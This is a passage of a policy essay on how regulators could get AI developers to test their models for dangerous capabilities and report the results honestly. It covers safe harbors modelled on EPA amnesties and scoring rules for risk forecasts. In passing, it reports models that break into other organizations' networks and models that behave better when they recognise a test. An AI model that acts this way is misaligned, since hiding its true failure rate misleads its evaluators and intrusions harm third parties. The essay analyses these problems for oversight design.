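| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Repeated attempts, tools, versions with fewer refusals |
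| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Safeguards removed |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details | One benchmark score | No | No | None |
| DeepSeek V4, Alibaba Qwen 3.5 Max, Mistral Large 3 | No | No | No | No | None |

A "no" means the developer published nothing, though it may have run tests privately. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), much of what developers know about their models' performance on internal evaluations remains undisclosed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the companies at the bottom of the table have bad results or no results.

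The four companies at the top test and publish a good deal, which one would not expect given the $65 million loss. One likely reason is that their customers, staff and governments would not treat an untested model as safe. These companies also sometimes assume a model is dangerous before tests have shown that it is. Meta rated Muse Spark as high-risk for biology and chemistry before safeguards, because it could not rule out a substantial contribution to an attack. Anthropic found it hard to say whether Claude Opus 4.7 had crossed the lower of its two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, and applied strong protections anyway. A developer that has already paid for safeguards has less to lose from a bad result, but once it has assumed the model is dangerous, it also has less need to find out exactly how dangerous.

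Some of the most informative tests are missing from the developers' reports. In a *human uplift trial*, researchers compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without a model's help. None of the nine developers reported such a trial for its model in the table, though Anthropic had run two for Claude Opus 4.6. None reported an independent review of its internal tests either. Uplift trials are slow and expensive, so their absence does not show that developers fear the results. A single survey also can't show whether disclosure duties have reduced testing.

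### Making developers test

One remedy is to require tests by law. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be the better rule if a government could control testing perfectly, but regulators rarely know what testing costs each firm. Required tests also cover only what the rule describes. American bicycle makers must test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. AI tests go out of date much faster than bicycle tests. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of hacking tests, in a single attempt, so requiring Cybench by law would reveal little about newer models. The EU code of practice instead asks signatories for state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended ones, which leaves more room for argument about what is enough.

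The US government has chosen voluntary tests of AI models' hacking ability, so a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reported in August that officials had settled the details but did not immediately say how they would measure or report results. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had still not published the framework.

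A regulator could instead treat an untested model as dangerous and restrict it until the developer tests it, much as drug regulators require trials before sale. In the example, the restriction has to cost the developer more than $65 million to make testing worthwhile, or more than $230 million if the developer thinks a bad result is as likely as a good one. This approach also burdens small developers whose models are harmless, and it encourages all developers to buy the cheapest test the regulator accepts. Suppose a weak test costs $1 million and catches only one in ten dangerous models. If outsiders take a clean result at face value, the weak test earns the developer $38 million even with mandatory disclosure, while the thorough test loses $65 million.

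Outside testers can prevent a developer from choosing a weak test. American and British government institutes tested GPT-5.5, as did several private organizations. But OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external tests finished only after it had deployed the model widely among its own staff. Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside tests before release. A developer that is free to refuse outside tests has the same reason to avoid them as to avoid running its own if the results will also be disclosed.

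*Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) models a profit-seeking tester that leaves some sellers untested. In its model, a regulator that wanted transparency would choose a less precise test that more sellers would take. For AI, the wider testing might not be worth the lost precision if the test missed the rare capabilities that matter most.

A subsidy makes sense when testing is worth more to society than to the developer. But in the example, paying for the $5 million test still leaves the developer $60 million worse off. The government would have to pay at least $65 million per model, and the developer could take the money and run a weak test. Subsidies suit small developers that can't afford a test better than large ones that fear the result.

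### Requiring enough effort

Allowing too few attempts can by itself cause underelicitation. If a model has a 10% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, it has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts and a 96% chance in 30. In the tests recorded by the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic reported Cybench results for single attempts, while Meta allowed up to 30, so their scores are hard to compare.

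*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) gives a theoretical reason to regulate test quality. When sellers choose their own tests, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate, and a planner could improve the information buyers get by raising the standard for a pass.

The EU code sets a general standard of effort by requiring signatories to use state-of-the-art methods to draw out a model's capabilities, matched to the abilities of people who might misuse it. Developers can mention such methods without showing that they are sufficient. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 50% on this point. The framework listed methods such as further training and the use of tools, but did not explain why they would match an attacker's efforts.

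A stricter standard could specify the number of attempts, the computing budget and the tools, and require testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that developers should report results both with and without safeguards, because most report only one. Results without safeguards show what someone could do after stealing the model or getting around its safeguards, while results with them show whether the safeguards work.

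A developer could still meet a numerical standard with a hundred badly designed attempts. A regulator could check for this by giving outside testers the same budget and comparing scores, though it would have to update the standard as methods improved.

A standard of effort also isn't enough by itself. In the example, it would require the thorough test, which loses $65 million, instead of the weak one, which earns $38 million, so a developer free to skip testing would skip it. The regulator would have to make skipping the test more expensive or disclosure cheaper. Thorough testing would become worthwhile if the developer's cost of disclosing a bad result fell from $500 million to below $175 million.

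## Protecting developers who report from penalties and lawsuits

The law can reduce what a developer loses by disclosing a bad result. It can lower the fine for any wrongdoing the report reveals, protect the developer from lawsuits, stop opponents from using the report as evidence, or keep the report confidential. A *safe harbor* is a legal promise of one or more of these protections to a party that meets stated conditions. Each protection removes a different part of the developer's loss but leaves someone else worse off.

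### What each protection is worth

Suppose a developer discovers that a model it has released can break into company networks. It had promised to add safeguards before the release but did not. If it reports the capability, it pays a $100 million fine for the missing safeguards and bears a disclosure cost of $500 million: $200 million from lost customers, $150 million from lawsuits, and $150 million from delays and restrictions. If it stays silent, there is a 30% chance that the finding comes to light. It would then pay a $600 million penalty, which includes the fine for the missing safeguards, plus the same disclosure cost. Its expected loss from silence is $330 million (30% of $1.1 billion), while reporting costs $600 million.

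| Protection | Cost of reporting with this protection alone | Who pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | $600 million | Nobody |
| No fine | $500 million | The public, if developers take less care to keep their promises |
| Immunity from lawsuits | $450 million | Victims, who lose their compensation |
| Report barred as evidence | $540 million, if this saves $60 million in lawsuits | Victims with no other proof |
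| Confidentiality | $400 million | Customers who would have chosen a safer model |

No single protection makes reporting cheaper than staying silent. Waiving the fine and keeping the report confidential together cut the cost of reporting to $300 million, and adding immunity from lawsuits cuts it to $150 million. That also makes the thorough test in the earlier example worth running, since disclosure had to cost less than $175 million. The remaining $150 million comes from delays and restrictions, which a regulator shouldn't waive because the purpose of the report is to get the model fixed.

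Protections also affect what developers do before they have anything to report. If a confession always cancels the fine, a developer can release a model without the promised safeguards and confess only if the model turns out to be dangerous. Immunity from lawsuits would also force a hospital that lost $10 million in a break-in to absorb the loss, and a developer that expects never to pay such claims has less reason to prevent break-ins.

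If a rule bars only a developer's report from being used as evidence, lawyers can still demand the test logs behind it, so the rule does little to harm victims or protect the developer. If the rule also bars the logs, a victim may have no proof left, and a developer could shield any embarrassing document by attaching it to a report.

Confidentiality may save less than the $200 million in the table, because customers can sometimes guess what was withheld. If a developer publishes its biology results but not its hacking results, a large customer may well ask why.

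### The chemicals amnesty of 1991

The United States once offered the chemical industry a bargain of this kind. Since January 1977, the Toxic Substances Control Act has required companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately when they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) explains this standard. The evidence usually falls short of proof. A company weighs how serious the effect is against how probable it is, and human exposure to the chemical matters less when the effect is more serious. If laboratory animals develop tumors or birth defects, EPA expects a report even if the chemical is still in research and the company believes nobody is exposed to it.

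A similar standard would suit tests of AI models, because the duty begins before anyone is hurt and before the company has reached a conclusion. But EPA found that some companies hadn't reported alarming studies because they had weighed them against everything else they knew about the chemical and decided they didn't count. A developer could likewise argue that its model breaking into seven of ten test networks means little because real networks have better defenses.

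Some companies complained that EPA's very high fines discouraged them from searching their old files, since they could be fined for any study they found and reported. EPA denied having changed its interpretation of the law, but in February 1991 it announced a one-time amnesty. A company that joined would search its files, hand over every reportable study, and pay $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for each other study, up to a total of $1 million.

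| Non-human studies handed over | Total penalty | Average per study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| 100 | $600,000 | $6,000 |
| 166 | $996,000 | $6,000 |
| 167 | $1,000,000 | $5,988 |
| 500 | $1,000,000 | $2,000 |

A company reached the cap with its 167th study, which cost it only $4,000, and any further studies were free. For studies of effects in humans, it reached the cap with the 67th. Once a company expected to reach the cap, it saved nothing by holding a study back. However, the companies that had withheld the most studies also paid the least per study. That is tolerable when an agency is clearing up old violations once, but a permanent cap would reward companies for letting unreported bad results accumulate.

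The amnesty gave companies generous relief from fines but much less protection of other kinds. It settled EPA's civil and administrative claims under the reporting duty for the studies a company submitted, but it gave no immunity from private lawsuits, so a worker who had fallen ill could still sue. Companies could ask EPA to keep information confidential, but they had to justify each request and supply a censored copy for the public. A company official had to certify that the final report was true, accurate and complete, and EPA kept the right to seek full penalties for any reportable study the company left out. EPA also warned that it would actively pursue violations by companies that stayed out of the program.

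EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program Modification* (1991) softened these terms in April, after companies wrote to the agency. The first version had treated every submitted study as an agreed violation, which a victim's lawyer could have quoted. Under the new wording, the company "neither admits nor denies" a violation. All its submissions together would count as one prior violation if it broke the reporting rule again. EPA also gave companies more time and promised a guide based on about 150 past cases. The agency feared a "data dump", in which companies hand over everything to be safe. The charge for each study discouraged this only until a company reached the cap.

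By 1996, 123 companies had settled with EPA under the program, according to EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*. EPA has received 25,222 initial notices of substantial risk since 1977, but this total combines the amnesty's submissions with ordinary ones. It doesn't show how many studies the amnesty brought out or how many of them revealed a serious hazard. Many companies have told EPA that they responded to reported findings, under the amnesty or otherwise, by warning workers and customers, changing labels or manufacturing methods, commissioning further studies, or stopping production. EPA also learned from the amnesty that its instructions needed work. It proposed new guidance in 1993 and published the final version ten years later, extending the reporting deadline from 15 to 30 days.

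A later case suggests how large the amnesty's discount may have been. According to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*, Hewlett-Packard agreed to audit its facilities after a 1998 complaint, with its liability for the audit capped at $600,000. It then submitted nine reports of substantial risk, each of which would have been a million-dollar case without the cap. If disclosure had no other costs, a company that could pay $6,000 instead of $1 million should report whenever it thinks the chance of discovery is above 0.6%. If publicity and lawsuits would cost it $5 million once the study became known, the chance of discovery would have to be at least 83%. An amnesty with low penalties therefore mainly attracts studies that would cost companies little to disclose.

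The same case also shows that the threat of penalties can prompt companies to disclose violations. EPA had been unable to penalize many of Hewlett-Packard's failures to give notice of chemical exports, so it changed its enforcement policy. The chemical manufacturers' trade association then asked EPA to work with it, and companies disclosed more than 10,000 violations of the export rule.

Secrecy has limited what the public learns from chemical reports. *Decades of Out of Control CBI* (2025), from the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, finds that more than 25% of substantial-risk notices contained confidentiality claims, and that 80% of those notices claimed the chemical's identity as confidential. The public therefore could not learn from at least a fifth of the notices which chemical was dangerous. Officials can also fall behind. In October 2025, EPA (2025) announced that it had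 cleared a backlog of more than 3,000 company notifications about chemical risks. A safe harbor for AI developers would achieve little if their reports sat in a similar backlog.

### Who uses a permanent discount

EPA's 1995 Audit Policy reduces fines for companies that report their own environmental violations. An EPA fine takes back what the company gained by breaking the rule and adds a "gravity" part as punishment. EPA waives the whole gravity part if the company finds the violation through systematic audits, discloses it within 21 days, corrects it within 60 days and takes steps to prevent a repeat. It waives 75% if the company finds the violation some other way but meets the other conditions. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that have caused or may cause serious harm. It is only a guideline, so companies can't enforce it.

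EPA advertised the number of companies that had reported their own violations under its Audit Policy. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) examined what those violations were, comparing 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, which involved about 3,400 violations, with more than 20,000 violations that EPA had found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-disclosed violations and 17% of the others. The average fine before any discount was $5,674 per violation under the policy, $17,800 in EPA's ordinary administrative cases and about $527,000 in court cases. In one case that EPA had publicized, the telephone company GTE disclosed 600 violations, 511 of which were for failing to notify authorities of batteries containing sulfuric acid.

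The size of the discount may be part of the explanation. Other costs aside, a company gains by confessing only if the share of the fine that EPA waives is larger than its chance of escaping detection, whatever the size of the fine. GTE had to pay only the $52,264 it had saved by not reporting its batteries. EPA waived the other 98% of the fine, so confessing made sense even if the chance of detection was only a little over 2%. A factory that skips expensive pollution controls saves much more. If its savings equal half its fine, EPA would waive only the other half, and the factory would gain by confessing only if its chance of detection exceeded 50%.

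An AI developer that earned $300 million by releasing a model without its promised safeguards is in much the same position as the factory. Few developers will confess if the regulator always takes the $300 million back, but if it never does, releasing the model and confessing later is profitable. The regulator could compromise by taking back only what the developer earned after it learned of the danger. A developer that reported within a week would then lose little, while one that waited a year would lose most of the money.

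Pfaff and Sanchirico offer other explanations. Some companies may confess to small violations to distract regulators from large ones. Companies may also fear private lawsuits, which are more likely to succeed after a company admits to illegal pollution than after it admits to missing paperwork. And some companies may find and fix serious problems without telling anyone, which would be a partial success that doesn't appear in EPA's records.

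In *Turning Themselves In*, Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the policy if EPA had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or singled them out in a special initiative. Larger facilities also disclosed more. By 2001, 26 states had passed laws that gave companies immunity for violations they reported, kept their internal environmental audits out of court (*audit privilege*), or did both. Short and Toffel found some evidence that immunity increased disclosure, but none that privilege did. Since 20 of the 26 states had adopted both protections, their effects must have been hard to separate. Privilege may also encourage companies to audit themselves but not to report what they find. Still, privilege can deprive victims of proof, and the lack of evidence that it increases disclosure weakens the case for it.

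Reporting may also be a sign that a company is improving. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a working paper by Toffel and Short (2008), compared 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with about 19,300 that had not, matching the two groups by industry and by two years of inspections, violations and enforcement actions. After disclosing, facilities had 20% fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks, than the comparison group. That was about 0.35 fewer a year, when facilities had averaged 1.7. The improvement was concentrated among facilities with no recorded violations or enforcement actions in the disclosure year or the two years before it, whose releases fell by 23%. Among the rest, releases fell by 7%, which could easily have been chance.

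Regulators inspected disclosing facilities 17% less often afterwards. Inspections fell by 23% for those with clean records, but there was no measurable reduction for those with poor records. Toffel and Short (2011) conclude that disclosing firms improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter scrutiny seemed justified. The comparison is careful, but companies chose whether to disclose, and those that did may have been about to improve anyway. The figures on accidental releases also come from the facilities' own reports.

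There is a case for protecting AI developers from penalties and lawsuits over what they report without trusting them on everything else. Otherwise, a developer could confess to something minor to avoid audits.

People often cite confidential aviation reporting as a model, but the evidence for it is thinner than its reputation suggests. The system began in 1975, and Toffel and Short quote a 2004 finding by Congress's auditors that the aviation regulator and NASA had no formal national program to measure its effectiveness. The system may still work well, but anonymity hides one pilot among thousands much better than it would hide one of a few AI developers. Disclosure could also cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars, a loss pilots rarely face when they report a hazard such as a confusing runway sign.

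### Proposals for AI developers

GovAI recommends piloting safe harbors to encourage candid, early reports of incidents. Alongside them, it recommends that independent investigators examine serious incidents and near misses, and that developers be required to plan repairs, with officials following up. Starting with a pilot is sensible because the chemicals amnesty produced little evidence about its results.

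Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in their reporting system. If a developer reports that its model can write malicious software, this protection might only stop a customer from suing over the report. Or it might also stop the victim of an attack from suing over the attack, which would be a much larger concession.

Brundage and colleagues focus mainly on protecting people who examine AI systems. They want "targeted" safe harbors for good-faith safety research and auditing, which would cover only auditors who follow established best practice and would avoid leaving a gap in liability. These safe harbors would not directly protect a developer that reports its own problems.

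The main objection to broad protection is that liability may give developers their reason to obey the other rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed framework under which a US government center would evaluate models before release. The center could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. The institute describes liability for severe harm, with "no blanket safe harbor", as the framework's backstop. If developers could escape liability by filing a report, the framework would lose that backstop.

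A narrower safe harbor could keep the report confidential and waive the fine and any *punitive damages*, which courts add as a punishment, while leaving victims their compensation. Suppose that, of the $150 million in lawsuits in the example, $100 million would compensate victims and $50 million would be punitive damages. Reporting would then cost the developer $250 million, still less than the $330 million it would expect to lose by staying silent. But at that cost the thorough test would not be worthwhile, so lawmakers who chose this safe harbor would also have to require developers to test.

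The federal bills may make immunity more consequential. According to Transformer, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Developers would then value immunity more, and victims would lose more if developers received it.

### When an investigation follows a disclosure

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other organizations, and both now face official inquiries. In October, the European Commission sent them requests for information, seeking more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organizations based in the EU (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The formal investigations planned for December could slip to January.

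In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios reported that Anthropic expected the inquiry might bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

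Investigating developers after they disclose a dangerous capability makes disclosure more expensive. If an investigation costs a developer $50 million in lawyers and lost time, and reporting makes one certain, the expected cost of reporting rises by $50 million. With a 30% chance of discovery, the expected cost of silence rises by only $15 million, which is $35 million less. This difference was probably smaller for the Hugging Face intrusion, because the hacked company could have revealed the breach itself. It would be larger for a test result that only the developer had seen.

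But a regulator has to check the reports it receives. The AI Office had found OpenAI's first report insufficient, and an agency that never followed up would invite incomplete reports. The outcome of the inquiries should matter more to developers. If the Commission fines a company that reported promptly as heavily as one that concealed a breach, others will learn to delay their reports. Stanciuc's account names OpenAI and Anthropic as targets of the inquiries but not Google, which revealed its own model's break-ins only after a newspaper asked. There may be good legal reasons for the difference, but a company deciding whether to report its next incident is likely to notice it.

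A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The FTC is relying on its existing power to examine unfair or deceptive practices, and it said people at other AI companies had received similar demands for testimony. In these responses, neither agency said what credit a developer would get for reporting an incident itself. Both could easily fix that by publishing a penalty discount in advance, as the EPA did.

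The FTC inquiry may affect public statements more than confidential reports. In deception cases, investigators compare what a company told consumers with what it did, so a developer that publishes detailed safety claims gives them more to check than one that publishes none. A confidential report to a government office contains no claims to consumers, although investigators might later use it to show what the company knew.

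On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. The Associated Press, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), also reported that Anthropic's chief executive had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive had said that safety work need not wait for one.

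The suit is about support for a slowdown, so it poses little direct risk to a developer that reports a finding to a regulator. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers share findings with one another. The suit could discourage this, because company lawyers may fear that a shared warning followed by several delayed releases would look like an agreement to delay. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could allow developers to exchange test results and safeguards but not to agree on release dates or prices.

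### Conditions for a safe harbor

EPA's Audit Policy is a useful starting point for the conditions, but two of them would do harm if lawmakers copied them for AI.

| Condition | EPA Audit Policy | A version for dangerous AI capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Promptness | Disclosure within 21 days of discovery | A first report within days of the result, even if analysis continues |
| Repair | Correction within 60 days in most cases | Safeguards or restricted access by a date set with the regulator |
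| No prior discovery | Disclosure before a regulator would probably have learned of the violation | Disclosure before an audit notice, insider complaint or press inquiry |
| Source of the finding | Not a test or check that the law requires | Any test, including a required one |
| Serious danger | No protection if the violation may have caused serious danger | Protection for revealing the danger, but not for causing harm |
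| Good faith | Cooperation, and no repeated violations | No protection for false reports, deleted logs or worse findings held back |

EPA gives no credit for violations that a company finds through legally required monitoring. That makes sense for a smokestack with a compulsory sensor, because the company would have had to report the reading anyway. For AI, the same rule would remove protection from the tests that regulators most want developers to run well. EPA's exclusion of violations that pose serious danger would be worse, because a dangerous-capability finding is by definition evidence that a model could cause severe harm.

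The reporting deadline should run from the date of the test result, because chemical companies have taken a long time to decide that a result matters. The first report could be incomplete, as it can be under the EU code.

Repair is harder for AI developers than it was for most companies that used EPA's policy, because nobody can reliably remove a skill from a model once other people have copies. A developer that has published its model's weights can't recall them, but it could still qualify by helping the likely victims protect themselves, for instance by giving hospitals details of the flaws its model can exploit.

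If developers lost all leniency once someone else discovered a problem, they would have nothing to gain by reporting it after a journalist had asked about it. A sliding scale works better, because Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning justifies a smaller penalty reduction for a late report. A developer may not know that an insider has already complained, so the reduction should depend on what the developer knew when it reported. Developers should have to preserve their messages so that officials can verify this.

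Protection should cover only what the report discloses. The chemicals amnesty worked this way, and withheld studies remained subject to full penalties. Under this rule, a developer that reported three break-ins and concealed four others would be protected only for the three it reported, and could lose even that protection for giving a false total. The rule also makes it less useful to confess to something minor to distract from something worse.

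Finally, the promise has to bind everyone who could use the report against the developer. EPA's amnesty was more dependable than its Audit Policy because it was a signed agreement, but it settled claims under only one section of one law. An AI developer that reports to California's emergency office might face legal action from the state's attorney general, the FTC, the European Commission and private plaintiffs. No single agency can promise protection from them all. Congress could limit what federal agencies and American courts do with a report, but a developer that sells in Europe would still need a separate promise from the Commission.

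## Using scoring rules to obtain honest risk estimates

Penalties, audits and safe harbors work best when developers are reporting facts, such as how many test networks a model broke into. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release also needs judgments, such as the probability that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. If a developer says 10% when it believes 30%, the regulator may not be able to detect the lie from the test logs. Even a disaster wouldn't prove the developer lied, since events with a 10% probability sometimes happen.

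A *proper scoring rule* is a formula that charges or pays forecasters according to what they predicted and what then happened, designed so that they expect to do best by stating what they really believe. Forecasters who lie about a probability therefore expect to lose money by it, and nobody has to prove that they lied. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) credits the idea to papers that Brier and Good published in the early 1950s.

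### Why honesty is the cheapest forecast

The *quadratic* or *Brier* rule charges a forecaster for the square of its error. Let x be the stated probability of an event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster pays

S(x − y)²,

where the stake, S, is the most it can lose. If it really believes the probability is q, it expects to pay

qS(1 − x)² + (1 − q)Sx² = S(x − q)² + Sq(1 − q).

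The forecaster can't change the last term. The term before it is zero when x equals q and positive otherwise, so an honest forecast has the lowest expected penalty.

With a stake of $100 million, a developer that believes the risk is 30% and says so expects to pay $21 million. If it reports 10% instead, it expects to pay $25 million. The lie saves $8 million if the event doesn't occur but adds $32 million if it does.

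Under the *logarithmic* rule, the forecaster pays −S ln(z), where z is the probability it gave to what happened. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) explains that every strictly convex function produces a proper scoring rule, so a regulator has infinitely many to choose from. The choice matters a great deal for rare disasters. Suppose a developer believes the risk is 1% but says 0.1%, and S is $1 billion. The lie raises its expected payment by only $81,000 under the quadratic rule, but by about $14 million under the logarithmic rule. However, the logarithmic charge has no upper limit. A developer that had put the risk at one in a million would owe $13.8 billion if the event happened.

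Both rules assume that forecasters care only about their average payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that the quadratic rule doesn't produce honest forecasts from people who dislike risk. A forecaster that says 50% pays the same amount whatever happens, so a cautious one will move its answer toward 50%. A regulator could correct for this if it knew how the forecaster valued money.

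A scoring rule that rewards honesty may still give developers too little incentive to research the risk. Under the quadratic rule with a maximum penalty of S, a developer that puts the risk at 20% expects to pay 16% of S. A perfect test would cut that expected penalty to zero, so a $5 million test is worth running if S is above about $31 million. A scoring rule can therefore encourage testing, whereas a duty to disclose alone discourages it.

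The regulator also has to ask about events specific enough to guide its decision. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* warns that a forecast loses useful information if it lumps together outcomes that call for different actions, such as minor and major failures. For example, the probability of "a security incident" is little help to an official who would tolerate a stolen password but not a hospital shutdown.

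### When money also depends on the forecast

A developer's forecast can affect its fees, its release date and its customers, as well as its score. Suppose each percentage point of stated risk costs it $5 million, or $500 million for the full range from 0 to 100%. Call this amount g. The developer now expects to lose

gx + S(x − q)² + Sq(1 − q),

which is smallest when

x = q − g/(2S).

The best report is therefore too low by g/(2S). *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) derives a general formula for this kind of bias. The version above applies that formula to a developer facing the quadratic rule, using illustrative dollar figures that are not from the paper.

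If S is $1 billion, the bias is 25 percentage points, so a developer that believes the risk is 40% reports 15%. If the regulator checks the outcome only a fraction a of the time, the developer expects to pay that fraction of the score, so aS replaces S in the formula.

| Stake | Bias if the regulator always checks | Bias if it checks one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 25 points | 125 points, so every developer says zero |
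| $5 billion | 5 points | 25 points |
| $25 billion | 1 point | 5 points |

No finite stake removes the bias, because small lies cost the developer so little. With S at $1 billion, understating the risk by one point saves the developer $5 million and costs it only $100,000 in expected score. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proves a similar result for companies that tell a regulator where they will use an AI system. Auditors choose their tests to match the declared uses, so a company gains by overstating the easy ones. The regulator later compares the declaration with real use and charges a quadratic penalty. A larger penalty limits how much failure the company can hide but never makes exact honesty its best choice. deVadoss concludes that a regulator should set the penalty according to how much hidden failure it can tolerate.

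If every developer lowers its report by the same 25 points, the regulator can add 25 points to each report. Lovén and Tarkoma note that a single published correction is enough in this case. But the regulator would have to know g, which probably differs between developers, and they have reason to misstate it. The regulator also can't correct reports of zero, since a developer that believes the risk is 5% and one that believes it is 24% would both report zero.

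Often the regulator either allows a release or blocks it, so the developer cares mainly about whether its forecast meets the threshold for approval. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the regulator can then set the approval threshold higher to allow for the exaggeration it expects. In their example, an agent reports its chance of success, and the regulator wants to approve agents whose true chance is at least 40%. Approval is worth 9% of S to the agent, which is exactly what an agent with a 40% chance expects to lose (0.3² of S) by claiming 70%. If the regulator sets the threshold at 70%, only agents above 40% gain by claiming at least that much, so the regulator approves the right agents even though many of their reports are false.

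The method becomes expensive when the regulator wants a high level of safety, such as approving only models with at least a 90% chance of being safe. Nobody can claim more than 100%, so a developer just below 90% has to exaggerate by only about ten points, which costs 1% of S. If a release is worth $500 million, S must be at least $50 billion to deter this. The logarithmic rule does better because it penalizes unjustified claims of near-certainty more heavily. With S at $1 billion, a bar of about 99.97% would separate developers who meet the 90% standard from those who don't, but a developer that met the bar and turned out to be wrong would owe at least $8.2 billion.

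*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) instead designs scores that offset the expert's interest in the decision. In the example, the regulator would pay the developer $5 million for each percentage point of risk it admitted. This would restore honesty, but the government would have to know the full cost of disclosure and refund it.

### When the outcome never appears

A scoring rule compares a forecast with an outcome, but if a regulator blocks a model's release, no one can observe what the model would have done. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) states the problem formally. A decision maker takes only one action and sees only its result, so an ordinary proper scoring rule no longer produces honest forecasts. For instance, an outside forecaster who is charged for mistakes risks a charge by saying a model is safe, but not by saying it is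 probably dangerous, because the regulator then blocks the release. A forecaster who wants to avoid charges will therefore always say the model is dangerous.

Releasing a model doesn't fully reveal whether a forecast of its risk was accurate. A dangerous model may cause no harm for years because nobody has tried to misuse it. A good warning can also prevent the event it predicts, for example by prompting hospitals to fix their software in time, and the forecaster then gets a worse score because the warning worked.

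*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists several remedies from earlier research. One is to choose actions partly at random, so that the forecast for every action has some chance of being scored. A regulator could release one in 100 of the models it considered too dangerous and multiply the scores for those models by 100, but this would be reckless. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes a zero-sum competition between at least two forecasters. A forecaster then has less to gain by steering the regulator toward an easily predicted outcome, because its rivals benefit too. Honest forecasts about actions the regulator is unlikely to take still require some randomness, and the developer still has its own interest in a release.

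A more practical remedy is to score the forecast against an independent retest, perhaps by the staff who check the auditors' work. The developer predicts what share of ten test networks the retesters will break into. If it predicts one in ten after a weak test and they break into seven, the developer pays 36% of S under the quadratic rule. This gives the developer a reason to test thoroughly before forecasting, and the regulator can retest a model without releasing it.

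A developer scored against a retest predicts the retest's result, which may differ from the actual danger. If retesters recognize only two-thirds of dangerous models and never raise a false alarm, a developer that believes its model has a 30% chance of being dangerous should honestly forecast a 20% chance that the retest finds it dangerous. A regulator that knew how often retests miss dangerous models could correct for this. But a retester friendly to the developer could stop testing once its result matched the developer's forecast, and the score would reward both for agreeing.

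AI models can also behave differently when they recognize a test. deVadoss's model illustrates this with a system that fails 10% of real tasks but recognizes half of all test tasks and fails 80% less often on those. Its failure rate in tests would be 6%, so scoring would reward forecasters for predicting 6% instead of 10%. deVadoss proposes drawing the tests at random from real use, with the auditor secretly fixing the selection in advance so neither side can change it later. This method suits common failures in a system people already use, but it can't help with a model the developer hasn't released.

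### Scoring forecasters against one another

If no outcome or retest is available, a regulator can compare one person's report with another's. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) introduced this method, called *peer prediction*. Each rater reports only what they observed. The scoring system uses that observation to compute a forecast of another rater's report, then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule.

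Suppose two teams test the same model, which has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Each team gets an alarming result 80% of the time if the model is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is safe. A team that gets an alarming result should believe there is a 57% chance that the other team did too, and a team that gets a clear result should put that chance at 14%. The system treats a report of "alarm" as a 57% forecast that the other team will report "alarm", treats a report of "clear" as a 14% forecast of the same event, and charges each team under the quadratic rule.

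| What the teams do | Average charge to the first team |
|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 14.9% of S |
| The first always says "clear" and the second is honest | 19.3% of S |
| Both always say "clear" | 1.9% of S |

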